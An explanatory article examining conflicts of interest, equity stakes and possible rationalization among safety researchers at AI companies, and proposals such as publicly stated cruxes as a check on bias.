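# Conflicts of interest and rationalization in the stated reasoning of safety researchers at AI companies

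## The dispute and the interests at stake

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also employ researchers to make them safe. These researchers test models for dangerous behaviour, look for ways to train them to be honest, and study how they work inside. Many of them think advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Their employers earn money by building it, so critics ask why they take the job. Some have answered publicly and at length, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did when he joined Anthropic in late 2025.

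A researcher who tests language models for signs of deception might publish a careful paragraph about her job, saying that her tests make dangerous models easier to catch and add very little to what the models can do. This is a differential impact argument, the claim that a piece of work helps safety more than it speeds up AI capabilities. She might add that if she resigned, the company would train its next model anyway, with someone less worried in her place. The question is how much weight a reader with no stake in the matter should give her paragraph.

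Readers can check some of a safety researcher's stated reasoning. If her tests are public, other researchers can run them. But readers cannot easily find out whether the tests also help the company release products sooner, whether managers act on her warnings, or who would replace her. They have to rely on her judgment on those points, and she has a conflict of interest because the question she is judging affects her own money, job and standing. Having a conflict of interest does not mean she has done anything wrong. A judge who owns shares in a company that comes before her court has one even if she would rule fairly.

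Suppose her conclusion is wrong, and the tests do more to speed up products than to catch dangerous models. She could have come to write the same paragraph in at least four ways.

- **Honest error.** She weighed the evidence evenly and it misled her. A researcher with nothing to gain would have made the same mistake.
- **Motivated reasoning.** She weighed the evidence so as to reach a conclusion she wanted, usually without noticing. Perhaps she went through the one unwelcome internal study line by line, looking for flaws, and accepted two welcome ones after reading the summaries.
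- **Rationalization.** She gave reasons that were not what produced her choice. She took the job because she liked the team and the pay, and worked out the argument a month later when a friend asked her about it.
- **Lying.** She believes that the tests mostly serve the product team, and she wrote the paragraph anyway.

Readers can't tell from the wording which of these cases applies. Even if they could, they still wouldn't know whether she is right, because both honest reasoning and rationalization can lead to true or false conclusions. How someone arrived at an argument matters only for the steps that readers have to take on trust.

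As an invented example, suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether a safety researcher's job does more good than harm. Suppose also that 90% of researchers whose work does good can defend it persuasively, and that 80% of those whose work does harm can too. A persuasive defence then multiplies the odds that the job does good by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the reader moves from 50% to about 53%. If only 30% of the researchers doing harm could produce such a defence, it would move the reader to 75%. Much of the dispute is about the rate for this group, meaning how often a capable person with something at stake ends up with a convincing case for a wrong conclusion.

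### Where the expectation of stated reasons came from

One proposed way to lower that rate is to ask researchers for their cruxes. A belief is a crux if learning that it was false would change the person's conclusion or decision. If the imagined researcher would resign on learning that her tests shortened the time to the next model by six months, then her belief that they do not is a crux, and other people can look for evidence on it. If she would stay regardless, the belief is not a crux, even if she spent most of her paragraph on it. The usage spread from the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose workshops in the 2010s taught an exercise called double crux. Two people who disagree look for one belief on which both their conclusions depend, and argue about that instead.

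A similar practice came from philanthropy. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, published the reasoning and calculations behind its recommendations, for instance of bednets against malaria. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, applied the practice to AI, and its staff wrote long reports meant to let a thoughtful reader who did not trust them follow the argument and find any mistakes. Many people in AI safety came up through these circles, and the explicit-reasoning norm, the expectation that researchers publish the reasons, models and cruxes behind their choice of work, comes largely from them. The norm is an imperfect fit for AI companies. Double crux assumes that both people want to find out who is right, and GiveWell's analysts had no financial stake in bednets, whereas safety researchers at AI companies may own shares in their employer.

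### Salary and equity

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders who wanted to know how much money was involved had to rely on job advertisements and forum comments. Anthropic then filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as companies must before selling shares to the public, and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic is therefore the best-documented case, but OpenAI's staff also hold equity, and Google DeepMind's receive stock in its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet is a much larger and more varied business, so its share price presumably depends less on any one decision about AI safety.

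Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, put Anthropic's personnel costs at more than $100,000 per person per month. Personnel costs can include stock awards, taxes and benefits, so this figure is not a measure of cash salary. Still, a researcher who depends on pay of this order has something to lose by annoying management, even if she owns no shares.

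Equity, meaning shares or options in the employer, is the larger interest. Staff come to own it (it "vests") over a period of service, commonly about four years at US technology companies, and those who leave early normally forfeit the unvested part. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. At the offer price of $83, these shares come to $232.5 billion, or a mean of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

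This mean is before tax and before the price that staff pay to exercise their options. The exercise price hardly matters. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gives an average of $2.91 a share, which would take only about $5 billion off the total. The spread between employees matters far more. Cameron cites an estimate by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 early ones more than $100 million, while Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that at least 400 hold more than $100 million. If Hill.com is about right, the median employee holds about $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. The totals also cover all staff, from researchers to salespeople, and include unvested awards.

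The value has changed a lot since the listing. The table applies the prospectus's share count to four prices. The first-day close comes from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), the November low from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the December price from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026).

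| | Share price | Employee options and stock units (gross) | Mean per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | $232 billion | $44 million |
| First-day close, 19 November | $97.17 | $272 billion | $51 million |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $207 billion | $39 million |
| Morning of 2 December | $112.71 | $316 billion | $60 million |

The mean holding therefore rose by about $20 million within ten days. A more typical researcher, with $10 million in stock, would lose $1 million if a warning took 10% off the share price. Such a warning is a statement against interest, meaning a public claim that could lose the speaker money or standing if people believed it.

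Staff cannot yet end their financial stake by selling their stock. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and that another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Canelakes adds that most holders face restrictions of up to 180 days, and the seven cofounders up to 365 days. Fore reports that the cofounders, who include Chris Olah, known for research on the inner workings of neural networks, hold about $19.9 billion each. They have pledged to give away 80% of it, though Canelakes notes that the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

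Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure of a year earlier, and investors are paying for growth well beyond that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the core of the business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to speed up the building of better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Many safety researchers consider this process among the most dangerous in the field. If Mowshowitz is right, a researcher at Anthropic who concluded that the company should not close the loop would be arguing against the main thing supporting the value of her own stock.

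Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a role for financial independence in the company's structure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, is supposed to consist of "financially disinterested" trustees. The people who test Anthropic's models for danger, however, can hold equity like their colleagues. By Mowshowitz's reading, employees and the founders together can also overrule the trust.

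### The donation match

Many Anthropic employees intend to give away much of their stock. Canelakes, drawing on plan documents filed with the prospectus, reports that about half the staff take part in a program through which Anthropic matches pledged shares, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. According to employees' comments on public forums, the three-for-one match covers up to half of a person's equity and applies to those who joined before roughly mid-2024, while the one-for-one match covers up to a quarter.

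An early employee with $40 million in stock who pledges half of it gives $20 million. Anthropic adds $60 million, so charities receive $80 million and the employee keeps $20 million. A later employee with the same holding who pledges the maximum gives $10 million, Anthropic adds another $10 million, and the employee keeps $30 million. With the match, the early employee owns or directs a total of $100 million, or 2.5 times the original stake, while the later employee owns or directs $50 million, or 1.25 times.

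Giving the money away removes part of the personal gain, but not the whole conflict of interest. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company pays the match in its own stock. The value of the gift therefore rises and falls with the share price. If the price halves, the early employee in the example loses $10 million and the charities lose $40 million. Someone who cares mainly about those charities has a larger stake in Anthropic's success after the pledge than before it, and may find the conflict harder to notice, since wanting more money to fight malaria or improve animal welfare does not feel like greed. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw some $53 billion in matches at $95 a share.

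The same money also gives people outside the company an interest. Pollard describes non-profits preparing to expand in the hope of donations from Anthropic's staff. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds AI safety work among other causes. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the couple behind it, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said the couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. An independent safety organisation that hopes for grants from any of these sources has a reason to soften its criticism of the company.

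### Interests other than money

Some Anthropic employees say that the people around them bias their beliefs more than their equity in the company does. A researcher who decides that her company does harm is also judging her colleagues, several of whom may be old friends. If nearly everyone she talks to shares an assumption, she may stop noticing that she is making it.

Status is another interest. Jobs at leading AI companies are hard to get, and journalists, officials and younger researchers pay attention to the people who have them. Staff also get to work with models before release, use computing power that few universities could afford, and hear what the company plans to do next. Researchers who leave give up this status and access, along with any influence these bring over how the company behaves. The work is often absorbing, and a researcher who enjoys her job has a reason to think well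 of it that is unrelated to its effects. Once she has defended the job in public, she also has a reputation for good judgment to protect.

Critics of the companies have similar interests. A researcher at an organisation that campaigns for a halt to AI development has friends, donors and an audience who expect a particular answer, and would lose something by changing sides, though seldom tens of millions of dollars. Financial interests are easier to remove than the others. A company can pay in cash instead of shares, and an employee can give up shares, but no such arrangement can remove the influence of friendships or the pleasure of interesting work.

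### Four positions

Some people in the field think company safety researchers should publish their reasons and say what would change their minds, because bias is easier to catch in a written argument. Sceptics reply that intelligent people can write a persuasive defence of almost any choice they have already made, so a persuasive defence is little evidence of how they made it. Many researchers inside the companies answer that they know about the pressures on them, have tried to allow for them, and still judge that they do more good by staying. Others would focus less on researchers' reasons and more on changing their incentives, for instance by paying safety staff in cash.

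## The case for making researchers state what would change their minds

Supporters of the explicit-reasoning norm can accept that researchers' persuasive defence of their own job is weak evidence by itself. They want researchers to add a crux that others can check later, which is harder to produce on demand.

### How a stated crux can expose bias

Take again the researcher who tests language models for signs of deception. She would go through four steps.

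1. She names a belief that her decision rests on, for instance that her company acts on her team's results.
2. She says what she expects to happen if the belief is true, and by what date.
3. The date arrives. Her original wording is still public, so she cannot quietly lower the bar.
4. If the expected thing has not happened, she either admits that the belief was false and acts on that, or announces that her decision now rests on something else.

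She could also say nothing, but readers would notice, because they know what she promised to answer and when. They would also notice if she quietly changed her reasons. If she started defending her job by saying that someone less careful would replace her, readers could compare that reason with her earlier one. Without the earlier statement, the new reason would have looked like the one she had held all along.

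One failed crux does not show that a researcher is biased, since she may have been unlucky or honestly wrong. Her response to the failure is more informative. If her stated reasons produced her choice, she should sometimes change it when they fail, whereas a rationalization can fail and be replaced without affecting the choice. A researcher who replaces three failed cruxes in a row and concludes each time that she should stay gives readers a reason for suspicion that they could not have found in any one of the arguments.

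Motivated reasoning is hard to catch. A researcher may read an ambiguous result in her own favour, or choose a test that her preferred view will easily pass. Stating in advance what result would change her mind should leave less room for a favourable reading. Psychologists have tested this assumption. She can still choose an easy test, but readers can see it and ask for a harder one.

Published cruxes could also reveal a bias across a group when nobody can pin it on any one member. Suppose 40 safety researchers each publish a crux and put 75% on its turning out true. About 30 of the beliefs should hold up. If only 15 do, the group has been too optimistic about its own usefulness, even though each of the other 25 researchers can plausibly plead bad luck. (This assumes that the cruxes do not all depend on the same event.)

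### Ngo's proposal

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, makes the most direct proposal of this kind in his essay *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). He argues that people making complicated decisions should state their cruxes, the beliefs their decisions depend on. Others should then expect them to acknowledge when events disprove those beliefs, or to say publicly that their cruxes have changed. The essay is mainly about how researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, ended up speeding up AI. Ngo thinks differential impact arguments leave a lot of room for rationalization, and he offers stated cruxes as one of several remedies. Another is a willingness to move away from money, prestige or power at least some of the time.

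Ngo prefers individuals to speak for themselves because group statements tend to become "accountability sinks", where no identifiable person answers for a decision. Lawyers and communications staff may have shaped a company's statement, and employees who doubted it may have let it pass. If it turns out to be wrong, each of them can say it was never quite their view. Ngo gives the example of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who by Ngo's account intended the company not to advance AI capabilities and later changed course. Ngo argues that if Amodei had discussed that intention in public, employees and outsiders could have responded properly when the company began to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

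Ngo also offers a personal crux, that research is robustly valuable to the extent that it aims at deep scientific understanding and people of high integrity carry it out. Even readers who disagree with this standard can check whether Ngo sticks to it or explains a change. The commitment is looser than the proposal seems to call for, because it has no date and two people could argue for years about whether a given project aims at deep understanding.

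### Earlier attempts

Open Philanthropy's reports on AI, written for readers who did not trust its staff, already followed some of these practices. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's guide to what it called reasoning transparency, says that readers of an analysis need to know, among other things, the author's biases and conflicts of interest and what could change the author's mind. One of his examples comes from his own report on treatments for insomnia. In the main text, he says that he found about 70 systematic reviews and thinks the list is fairly complete. In a footnote, he makes a more precise claim that a sceptic could test by looking for missed reviews: he is 70% confident that he missed fewer than five that appeared online before October 2015 and covered at least five randomised trials.

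Few readers examine these reports in depth. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy from 2019 to 2025, recalls that his team knew most of its audience wouldn't, but thought it important that they could. *Challenges of transparency*, an essay on the same practice, expresses doubt that any reader checks most of the claims, and attributes the credibility to a reader's ability to pick any claim that looks unlikely and trace its support. A writer who cannot predict which claim a reader will pick has a reason to be careful with all of them. But these reports dealt with AI, health and charity, and seldom with whether the author should be doing the job at all.

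In 2022 Rob Bensinger made a similar demand of AI companies on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. OpenAI had just published its approach to alignment, which relied on using AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach, but they praised OpenAI for publishing it and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans. A plan could branch where the company was uncertain and leave sensitive details vague. Its main use would be to force the company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, so that people could spot inconsistencies and notice when new information undermined a step.

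Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. A commenter found it hard to believe they had done so little strategic thinking, but easier to believe that they had no consensus or no clear written document. If so, a published plan might not have represented what anyone at the company thought. Staff who favour the same policy for different reasons do not share a crux, which is another reason to ask them individually.

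Raymond Arnold helps run LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In *Taking technical philosophy more seriously* (Arnold, March 2025), he set out what he took to be Anthropic's worldview and asked individual staff members where they disagreed with him. Years of arguing with Anthropic employees had convinced him that its leaders were at least reasonably earnest, so he wanted to argue with their beliefs and leave their motives aside. His central question was whether making superhuman AI safe would require a pause of 10 to 30 years. He thought it at least 60% likely that the problem was very hard, and said that even a 15% chance of needing such a pause would make it crazy to race as Anthropic was doing.

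Arnold and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, had found a double crux. Hatfield-Dodds had agreed in conversation that 15% would be a crux, but he put the chance at about 5%, and on later reflection at 2% to 5%. Arnold admitted that if he believed 5%, he would be unsure how to weigh the danger against the danger of people misusing AI.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the independent safety organisation Redwood Research, then replied that he also put the chance at around 5%, but that raising it to 15% or even 50% would hardly affect his strategy. He guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause would cut the overall risk from about 40% to 20%. Because a one-year pause is far easier to bring about than a 20-year one, he thought it made sense to work for the shorter pause even if the longer one would be safer. Arnold conceded that his argument was not very persuasive as he had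 put it. Although Hatfield-Dodds and Greenblatt held nearly the same estimate, evidence against it might therefore have changed Hatfield-Dodds's conclusion but not Greenblatt's, a difference nobody could have known about without asking them.

Greenblatt also guessed that Anthropic's leaders put the risk of AI pursuing unintended goals at about a fifth of his own estimate, and that outspoken members of its alignment team were closer to his view. If he was right, a statement in Anthropic's name would have hidden one of the company's most important internal disagreements.

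The exchange did much less to expose bias. Arnold suspected that Anthropic employees had biased reasons for rating the risk so low, and nothing in the answers could confirm or refute this. Nobody can observe whether safe AI requires a pause of decades until it is too late to inform the decision to race, so the gap between 5% and 15% may never be tested. Another commenter, who claimed to be more like an average Anthropic employee than Arnold was, came closer to naming a condition that an outsider could check. This person wanted to see successful researchers use the kind of philosophical reasoning Arnold favoured to produce important results in machine learning, such as more efficient versions of an existing model design.

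### The call for a public stance

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, published in September 2025, Bagiński and Buteau asked researchers to do something harder. They wrote that many people who join AI companies to work on safety think the companies are in a race with an unacceptable chance of ending in human extinction or disempowerment, and that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking that humans do. Bagiński and Buteau want these researchers to say so publicly, and to add that a saner world would agree not to build such systems until it knew how to do so safely. Researchers could protect their standing by avoiding words such as "insane".

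The demand fits a common justification for working at these companies. A researcher may say she stays only because the race will go on without her. If that is her real reason, she should want everyone to stop, and she can say so without contradicting her decision to stay. If she never says it, readers may start to doubt that it is her reason.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, replied in the comments that he would not do it. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and expected to achieve more by supporting policies with a better chance. He did not think alignment was so hard that every plan under current methods must fail. He also expected that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people at the company and reduce his influence there. He wrote that readers were free to hold this against him, but that they should consider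 that he might disagree before concluding that he was corrupt.

He has a point, because Bagiński and Buteau ask for a particular conclusion as well as for openness. If readers counted only support for a ban as honest, they would sort researchers by opinion and learn little about bias. Nanda had also just done part of what the explicit-reasoning norm requires, by giving his reasons under his own name where critics could answer them.

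Soares answered that he thought policymakers were unsure whether the danger was real partly because people at the companies so rarely said that the world would be better off without the race. He thought even 12 respected people at one company saying so could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda doubted that a few more voices would matter when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had already spoken out. He would have been shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees signed up. He was more sympathetic to raising the matter internally, for instance in a widely shared memo, and Soares agreed that this was probably even better for researchers with a low public profile.

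Nanda also said that communications departments often insist on a right to edit podcasts, and that an employee who repeatedly embarrassed the company would probably lose permission to appear on them. He thought audiences should always assume that someone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. If he is right, they should also discount the cruxes that company researchers state in public. The exception is a crux with observable consequences, which outsiders can check without trusting the speaker.

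An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities gave one of the most useful answers. This person was about 70% confident that a global moratorium of a few decades would be better than the present course, but thought their own work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence. They wrote that they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt the same way and would act on it. This is a real crux, and possibly unwelcome to their employer, but it lacks a threshold. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. That is less than a moratorium, and it is unclear from the comment whether 1,100 people would count as a large fraction.

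Researchers could use a pledge to state a numerical condition for stopping work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) suggests that employees promise to stop work on advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees of each leading company sign the same promise. A survey would first establish whether they would sign any version of it. If N were 200, say, anyone could count the signatures from each company and see whether the promise had taken effect.

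### Turning a vague justification into a crux

Suppose the imagined researcher says, "My work helps safety more than it speeds up capabilities." No event could clearly count against this. It compares two quantities that nobody has measured, and it has no date. To make it checkable, a friend might ask her how the work helps. She answers that her team finds dangerous behaviour, and that the company then fixes the model or holds it back. Those are events, and an AI company that publishes safety reports on its models could mention them there. In January 2027 she could write:

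> I stay because my team's tests change what this company releases. If we report serious problems in two or more models during 2027, I think there is a 70% chance that the company will delay or retrain at least one of them because of our results and say so in its published safety report. If it releases them all unchanged and on schedule, I was wrong, and by the end of March 2028 I will either resign or publish my new reason for staying. A named researcher at another organisation, who holds no stock in the company, will post the result in January 2028.

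The condition about serious problems matters because a year without delays would prove little if the models had behaved well. The percentage lets readers compare her confidence with how often companies have delayed models before, and if delays are routine, 70% is too easy a test.

A reader can now learn much more than from her original paragraph. Suppose the reader starts at even odds that her job does good, and accepts her 70% chance that her tests will lead to a delay or retraining if it does. If it does not, the reader puts that chance at 20%. If the tests do lead to a delay or retraining, the reader's odds are multiplied by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and the probability that her job does good rises from 50% to about 78%. Otherwise the odds are multiplied by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the probability falls to about 27%. In the earlier example, a persuasive defence alone raised it only to 53%.

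The statement covers only half of her claim. To check whether the tests also speed up products, she would need help from a colleague or an outsider who had signed a confidentiality agreement. The company could also credit her team with a delay that had another cause.

She might prefer a softer commitment. One suggestion in the discussion of *Selling out to AI companies is bad* is that company staff publish "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider reversing course, as well as "red lines", at which they commit to doing so. Carlsmith published something like a yellow line when he joined Anthropic. He wrote that he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if he found he could not do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted. He set no numerical threshold, but readers can follow what he publishes. He also said that whether Anthropic as a whole does good is not decisive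 for him, so critics know that winning that argument might not change his decision.

### Who checks, and what evasion costs

*A frontier AI company should shut down* asks three questions of people who think a safety-minded company should close under some circumstances but not yet. Under what conditions should it close, how will anyone know when they are met, and why expect the company to follow through? The same questions apply to a researcher's promise to leave. A researcher who states what would change their mind answers only the first. To answer the other two, someone with access to the evidence has to check whether the conditions are met, and the researcher has to lose something by ignoring the result.

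Ngo would rather have individuals do the checking than a central body, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough. He wants them to demand honest public conversations, judge how sincere the answers are, and use that judgment to decide whom to work for, fund and associate with. Losing that support is a real penalty in a small field where reputation matters. But if everyone is responsible for checking, there is a risk that nobody keeps the list of dates. Many of the people best placed to check are also friends of the researchers, or work for non-profits that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff.

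Without a penalty, the exercise may produce only paperwork. In *When would you leave Anthropic*, Lovkush recalls suggesting to an Anthropic capabilities researcher that company staff publish the red lines that would make them leave. The researcher predicted that people would treat this as a checkbox exercise and copy a standard statement, with no consequences. Lovkush then proposed that staff declare every six months that they had weighed the risks and benefits of their job and decided to stay or leave. He conceded that people could copy this too, but guessed that most would not post it without doing the thinking. They ended with the idea of a private discussion every six months, which might help the researcher think but would give outsiders nothing to check. Lovkush says his memory of the conversation is very shaky, so the anecdote is more useful for explaining the objection than for showing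 what company staff believe.

Publishing a precise crux exposes a researcher to public failure, which a colleague can avoid by publishing nothing. If readers punish only visible failure, sensible researchers will stay silent or write something too vague to fail. Supporters of the norm would therefore have to think better of someone who admits a failed crux than of someone who declines to state one without giving a reason. They would also have to make some allowance for silence, since an employer's media rules may explain it.

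People who act on their cruxes may also go unnoticed. In a comment on Ngo's essay, a member of the research group ACS recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, but decided not to write about them and worked on something else. The member said the group got almost no credit for its restraint and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

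## The case that fluent rationalization passes the test

Sceptics of the explicit-reasoning norm doubt that it filters out the right people. A field that trusts people who explain themselves well may end up trusting people who rationalize fluently.

### Reasons written after the conclusion

Many people in AI safety know this objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them contains a diamond. Various signs are evidence of which one it is, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers his services to the two owners, and the owner of box B outbids the owner of box A. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favours A.

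Even if everything on the sheet is true, the arguer would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, so a reader can learn from it only which owner bid more. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a curious inquirer who first lists all the signs on both boxes and then writes down an 85% probability that the diamond is in box B. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, so the number carries information about the boxes.

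Yudkowsky's other example is a driver who looks for reasons not to replace his squealing brakes. The driver is really following the rule "Never repair anything expensive", and his risk of a crash depends on how good that rule is. The reasons he finds afterward don't change that risk. Similarly, if the imagined safety researcher took her job because she liked the team and the pay, her chance of doing good is the same as for other people who choose jobs that way, and the paragraph she writes a month later does not raise it.

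Her choice could still be right. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to the essay, focuses on how good the process that picked the conclusion was. If a driver replaces the brakes because the manual says to, then makes up a cleverer reason afterwards, the brakes still work. Similarly, a researcher who took a job on a wise friend's advice and made up other reasons later could still have chosen well.

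Few people's conclusions are completely fixed before they start reasoning. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines someone who starts with a tentative answer of 65 when an unbiased person would say 45, then works through the arguments and ends at 55. The reasoning has moved this person's answer, but only half as far as it should have.

Readers can also protect themselves by examining the evidence directly. Another commenter asked whether any forms of argument are safe from sabotage by a clever arguer. Someone suggested machine-checked proofs and, with more difficulty, experiments that onlookers can verify, but had no answer for "squishier topics". Whether a safety job does more good than harm is a squishy topic, because much of the evidence is unavailable to readers.

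### What a persuasive case is worth

dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, argues that a hired arguer's convincing case is still some evidence for its claim, although Yudkowsky's parable suggests it is none. dkl9 reasons that convincing arguments are difficult to make, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources cannot make one. An arguer is therefore usually more likely to produce a convincing argument for a true claim than for a false one.

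The table extends the earlier invented example of a persuasive defence to three other things a reader might see. The reader again starts at even odds, this time on whether a researcher is a sound reasoner or a rationalizer.

| What the reader sees | Share of sound reasoners | Share of rationalizers | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the researcher is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An articulate case for the job | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
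| No articulate case | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| A public admission that a crux failed | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% |
| A failed crux and no admission | 30% | 80% | 0.375 | 27% |

On these figures, lacking an articulate case hurts a researcher much more than having one helps her. That would be unfair to sound reasoners who write badly, and it gives everyone a reason to practise making such a case.

The selection effect appears if researchers also differ in fluency. Take 400 researchers, of whom half are sound reasoners and half are fluent, with the two traits independent. Suppose 98% of the fluent researchers can produce an articulate case, whether or not they are sound. Among the others, 82% of the sound reasoners and 62% of the rationalizers can. The overall pass rates are then 90% for sound reasoners and 80% for rationalizers, as in the table. Of the 340 researchers who pass, 180 (53%) are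 sound and 196 (58%) are fluent. Demanding reasons raises the share of sound reasoners by 3 percentage points and the share of fluent researchers by 8.

Reading more by the same researcher may not help, because a fluent rationalizer who can write one persuasive essay can probably write ten. A reader who treated ten such essays as independent evidence would become 76% confident that the researcher is sound, but most of that increase in confidence would be unjustified.

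An admission of failure is much better evidence in the table because rationalizers seldom make one. If readers began to reward admissions, rationalizers might learn to make them, perhaps about cruxes that matter little to them. If half of them did, an admission would raise the reader's estimate to only 58%. Ngo's proposal that people state their cruxes therefore works best when admitting failure means losing something, such as a job or a favourite project.

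### Ngo's diagnosis

Ngo proposed stated cruxes as a remedy, but much of *What just happened?* explains why the reasons stated over the past decade went wrong. He blames one mistake by individuals and another by the group around them.

The individual mistake was to justify research by its marginal consequences, meaning the difference that one more person or project makes. To estimate that difference, a researcher has to compare the actual world with one in which she did something else. Nobody can observe these alternatives, and she can choose which ones to consider. If she wants to build a larger model, she can imagine a careless rival building it first, and if she wants to publish a technique, she can imagine someone else finding it within months. Ngo thinks money, prestige or a strong wish to matter will lead people to imagine the alternatives that suit them.

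Some of these comparisons are even correct. Suppose three companies are each about to release a powerful product, and the public will have it this year if any one of them goes ahead. A researcher at each company can truthfully say that her team's restraint would change almost nothing, but if all three teams held back, the release might come two years later. In Ngo's account of the race to build chatbots, the "someone else" who would have gone ahead was often another researcher who was also worried about AI and reasoned the same way.

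Ngo compares these arguments to an investor's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The investor has to predict what other people making the same calculation will do, and adds to the bubble in the meantime. He does not trust himself, or almost anyone else in the field, to reason well about such cases.

The argument can also be circular. Ngo gives a toy example in which someone defends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The defender says the work is good for alignment because it will leave more time later, and the extra time is good because researchers can use it for more work of the same kind, which is good for alignment. Each step sounds reasonable, but together they don't show that the work makes AI safer. Ngo does not accuse any particular person of reasoning this way. He thinks the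 community lost the ability to tell such arguments from better ones.

Ngo thinks the group's mistake was being too charitable. People in AI safety tended to assume that those they disagreed with were honestly mistaken, and they were afraid to criticise powerful people in public. So even when several of them privately suspected that someone was rationalizing or lying, the suspicion never became common knowledge. Ngo includes himself in this criticism. When he reread an old post that questioned the field's silence about the AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, which he thinks he did because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company.

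But charity is useful, because people who expect accusations of bad faith may stop explaining themselves, which leaves readers with nothing to check. Ngo's complaint is more convincing where critics said nothing than where they addressed an argument without questioning its author's motives.

### The overhang argument

Ngo's fullest example is the overhang argument, the claim that faster AI progress now prevents a more sudden and dangerous jump later. AI progress depends on inputs such as computer chips, better algorithms, money, and knowledge of what existing models can do. If one input falls behind, the others build up unused. When it catches up, capabilities jump, leaving people little time to notice problems and respond. On this argument, researchers should advance the lagging input early, so that AI arrives sooner but the most dangerous stretch of progress is spread over more time.

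Suppose capability is hardware multiplied by software, both start at 1, and hardware doubles every year. Suppose also that the dangerous stretch runs from a capability of 16 to 256.

- **Software advances from the start.** It doubles every year, so capability reaches 16 in year 2 and 256 in year 4. The world has two years in the dangerous stretch.
- **Software waits, then catches up at once.** It stays at 1 until year 4, when hardware alone has brought capability to 16. Researchers then collect four years of easy improvements in one, and capability reaches 512 by year 5. The world has less than a year.
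- **Software waits, then takes its time.** It starts doubling every year from year 4, and capability reaches 256 in year 6. The world again has two years in the dangerous stretch, and it has had two more years to prepare.

The argument for speeding up depends on the second case being more realistic than the third. It requires that delayed progress come in a rush and that something else, usually hardware, limit progress if the rush happens early.

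Ngo traces the idea back at least to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, where it was a background consideration. People later used it to justify their own work. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, wrote that low investment in AI agents built on language models would leave "dry tinder", and that more investment now would significantly slow progress later. Elsewhere he argued that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then advance it more abruptly. He also thought it would be significantly better if training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because slowing the growth of spending now would leave room for faster growth later.

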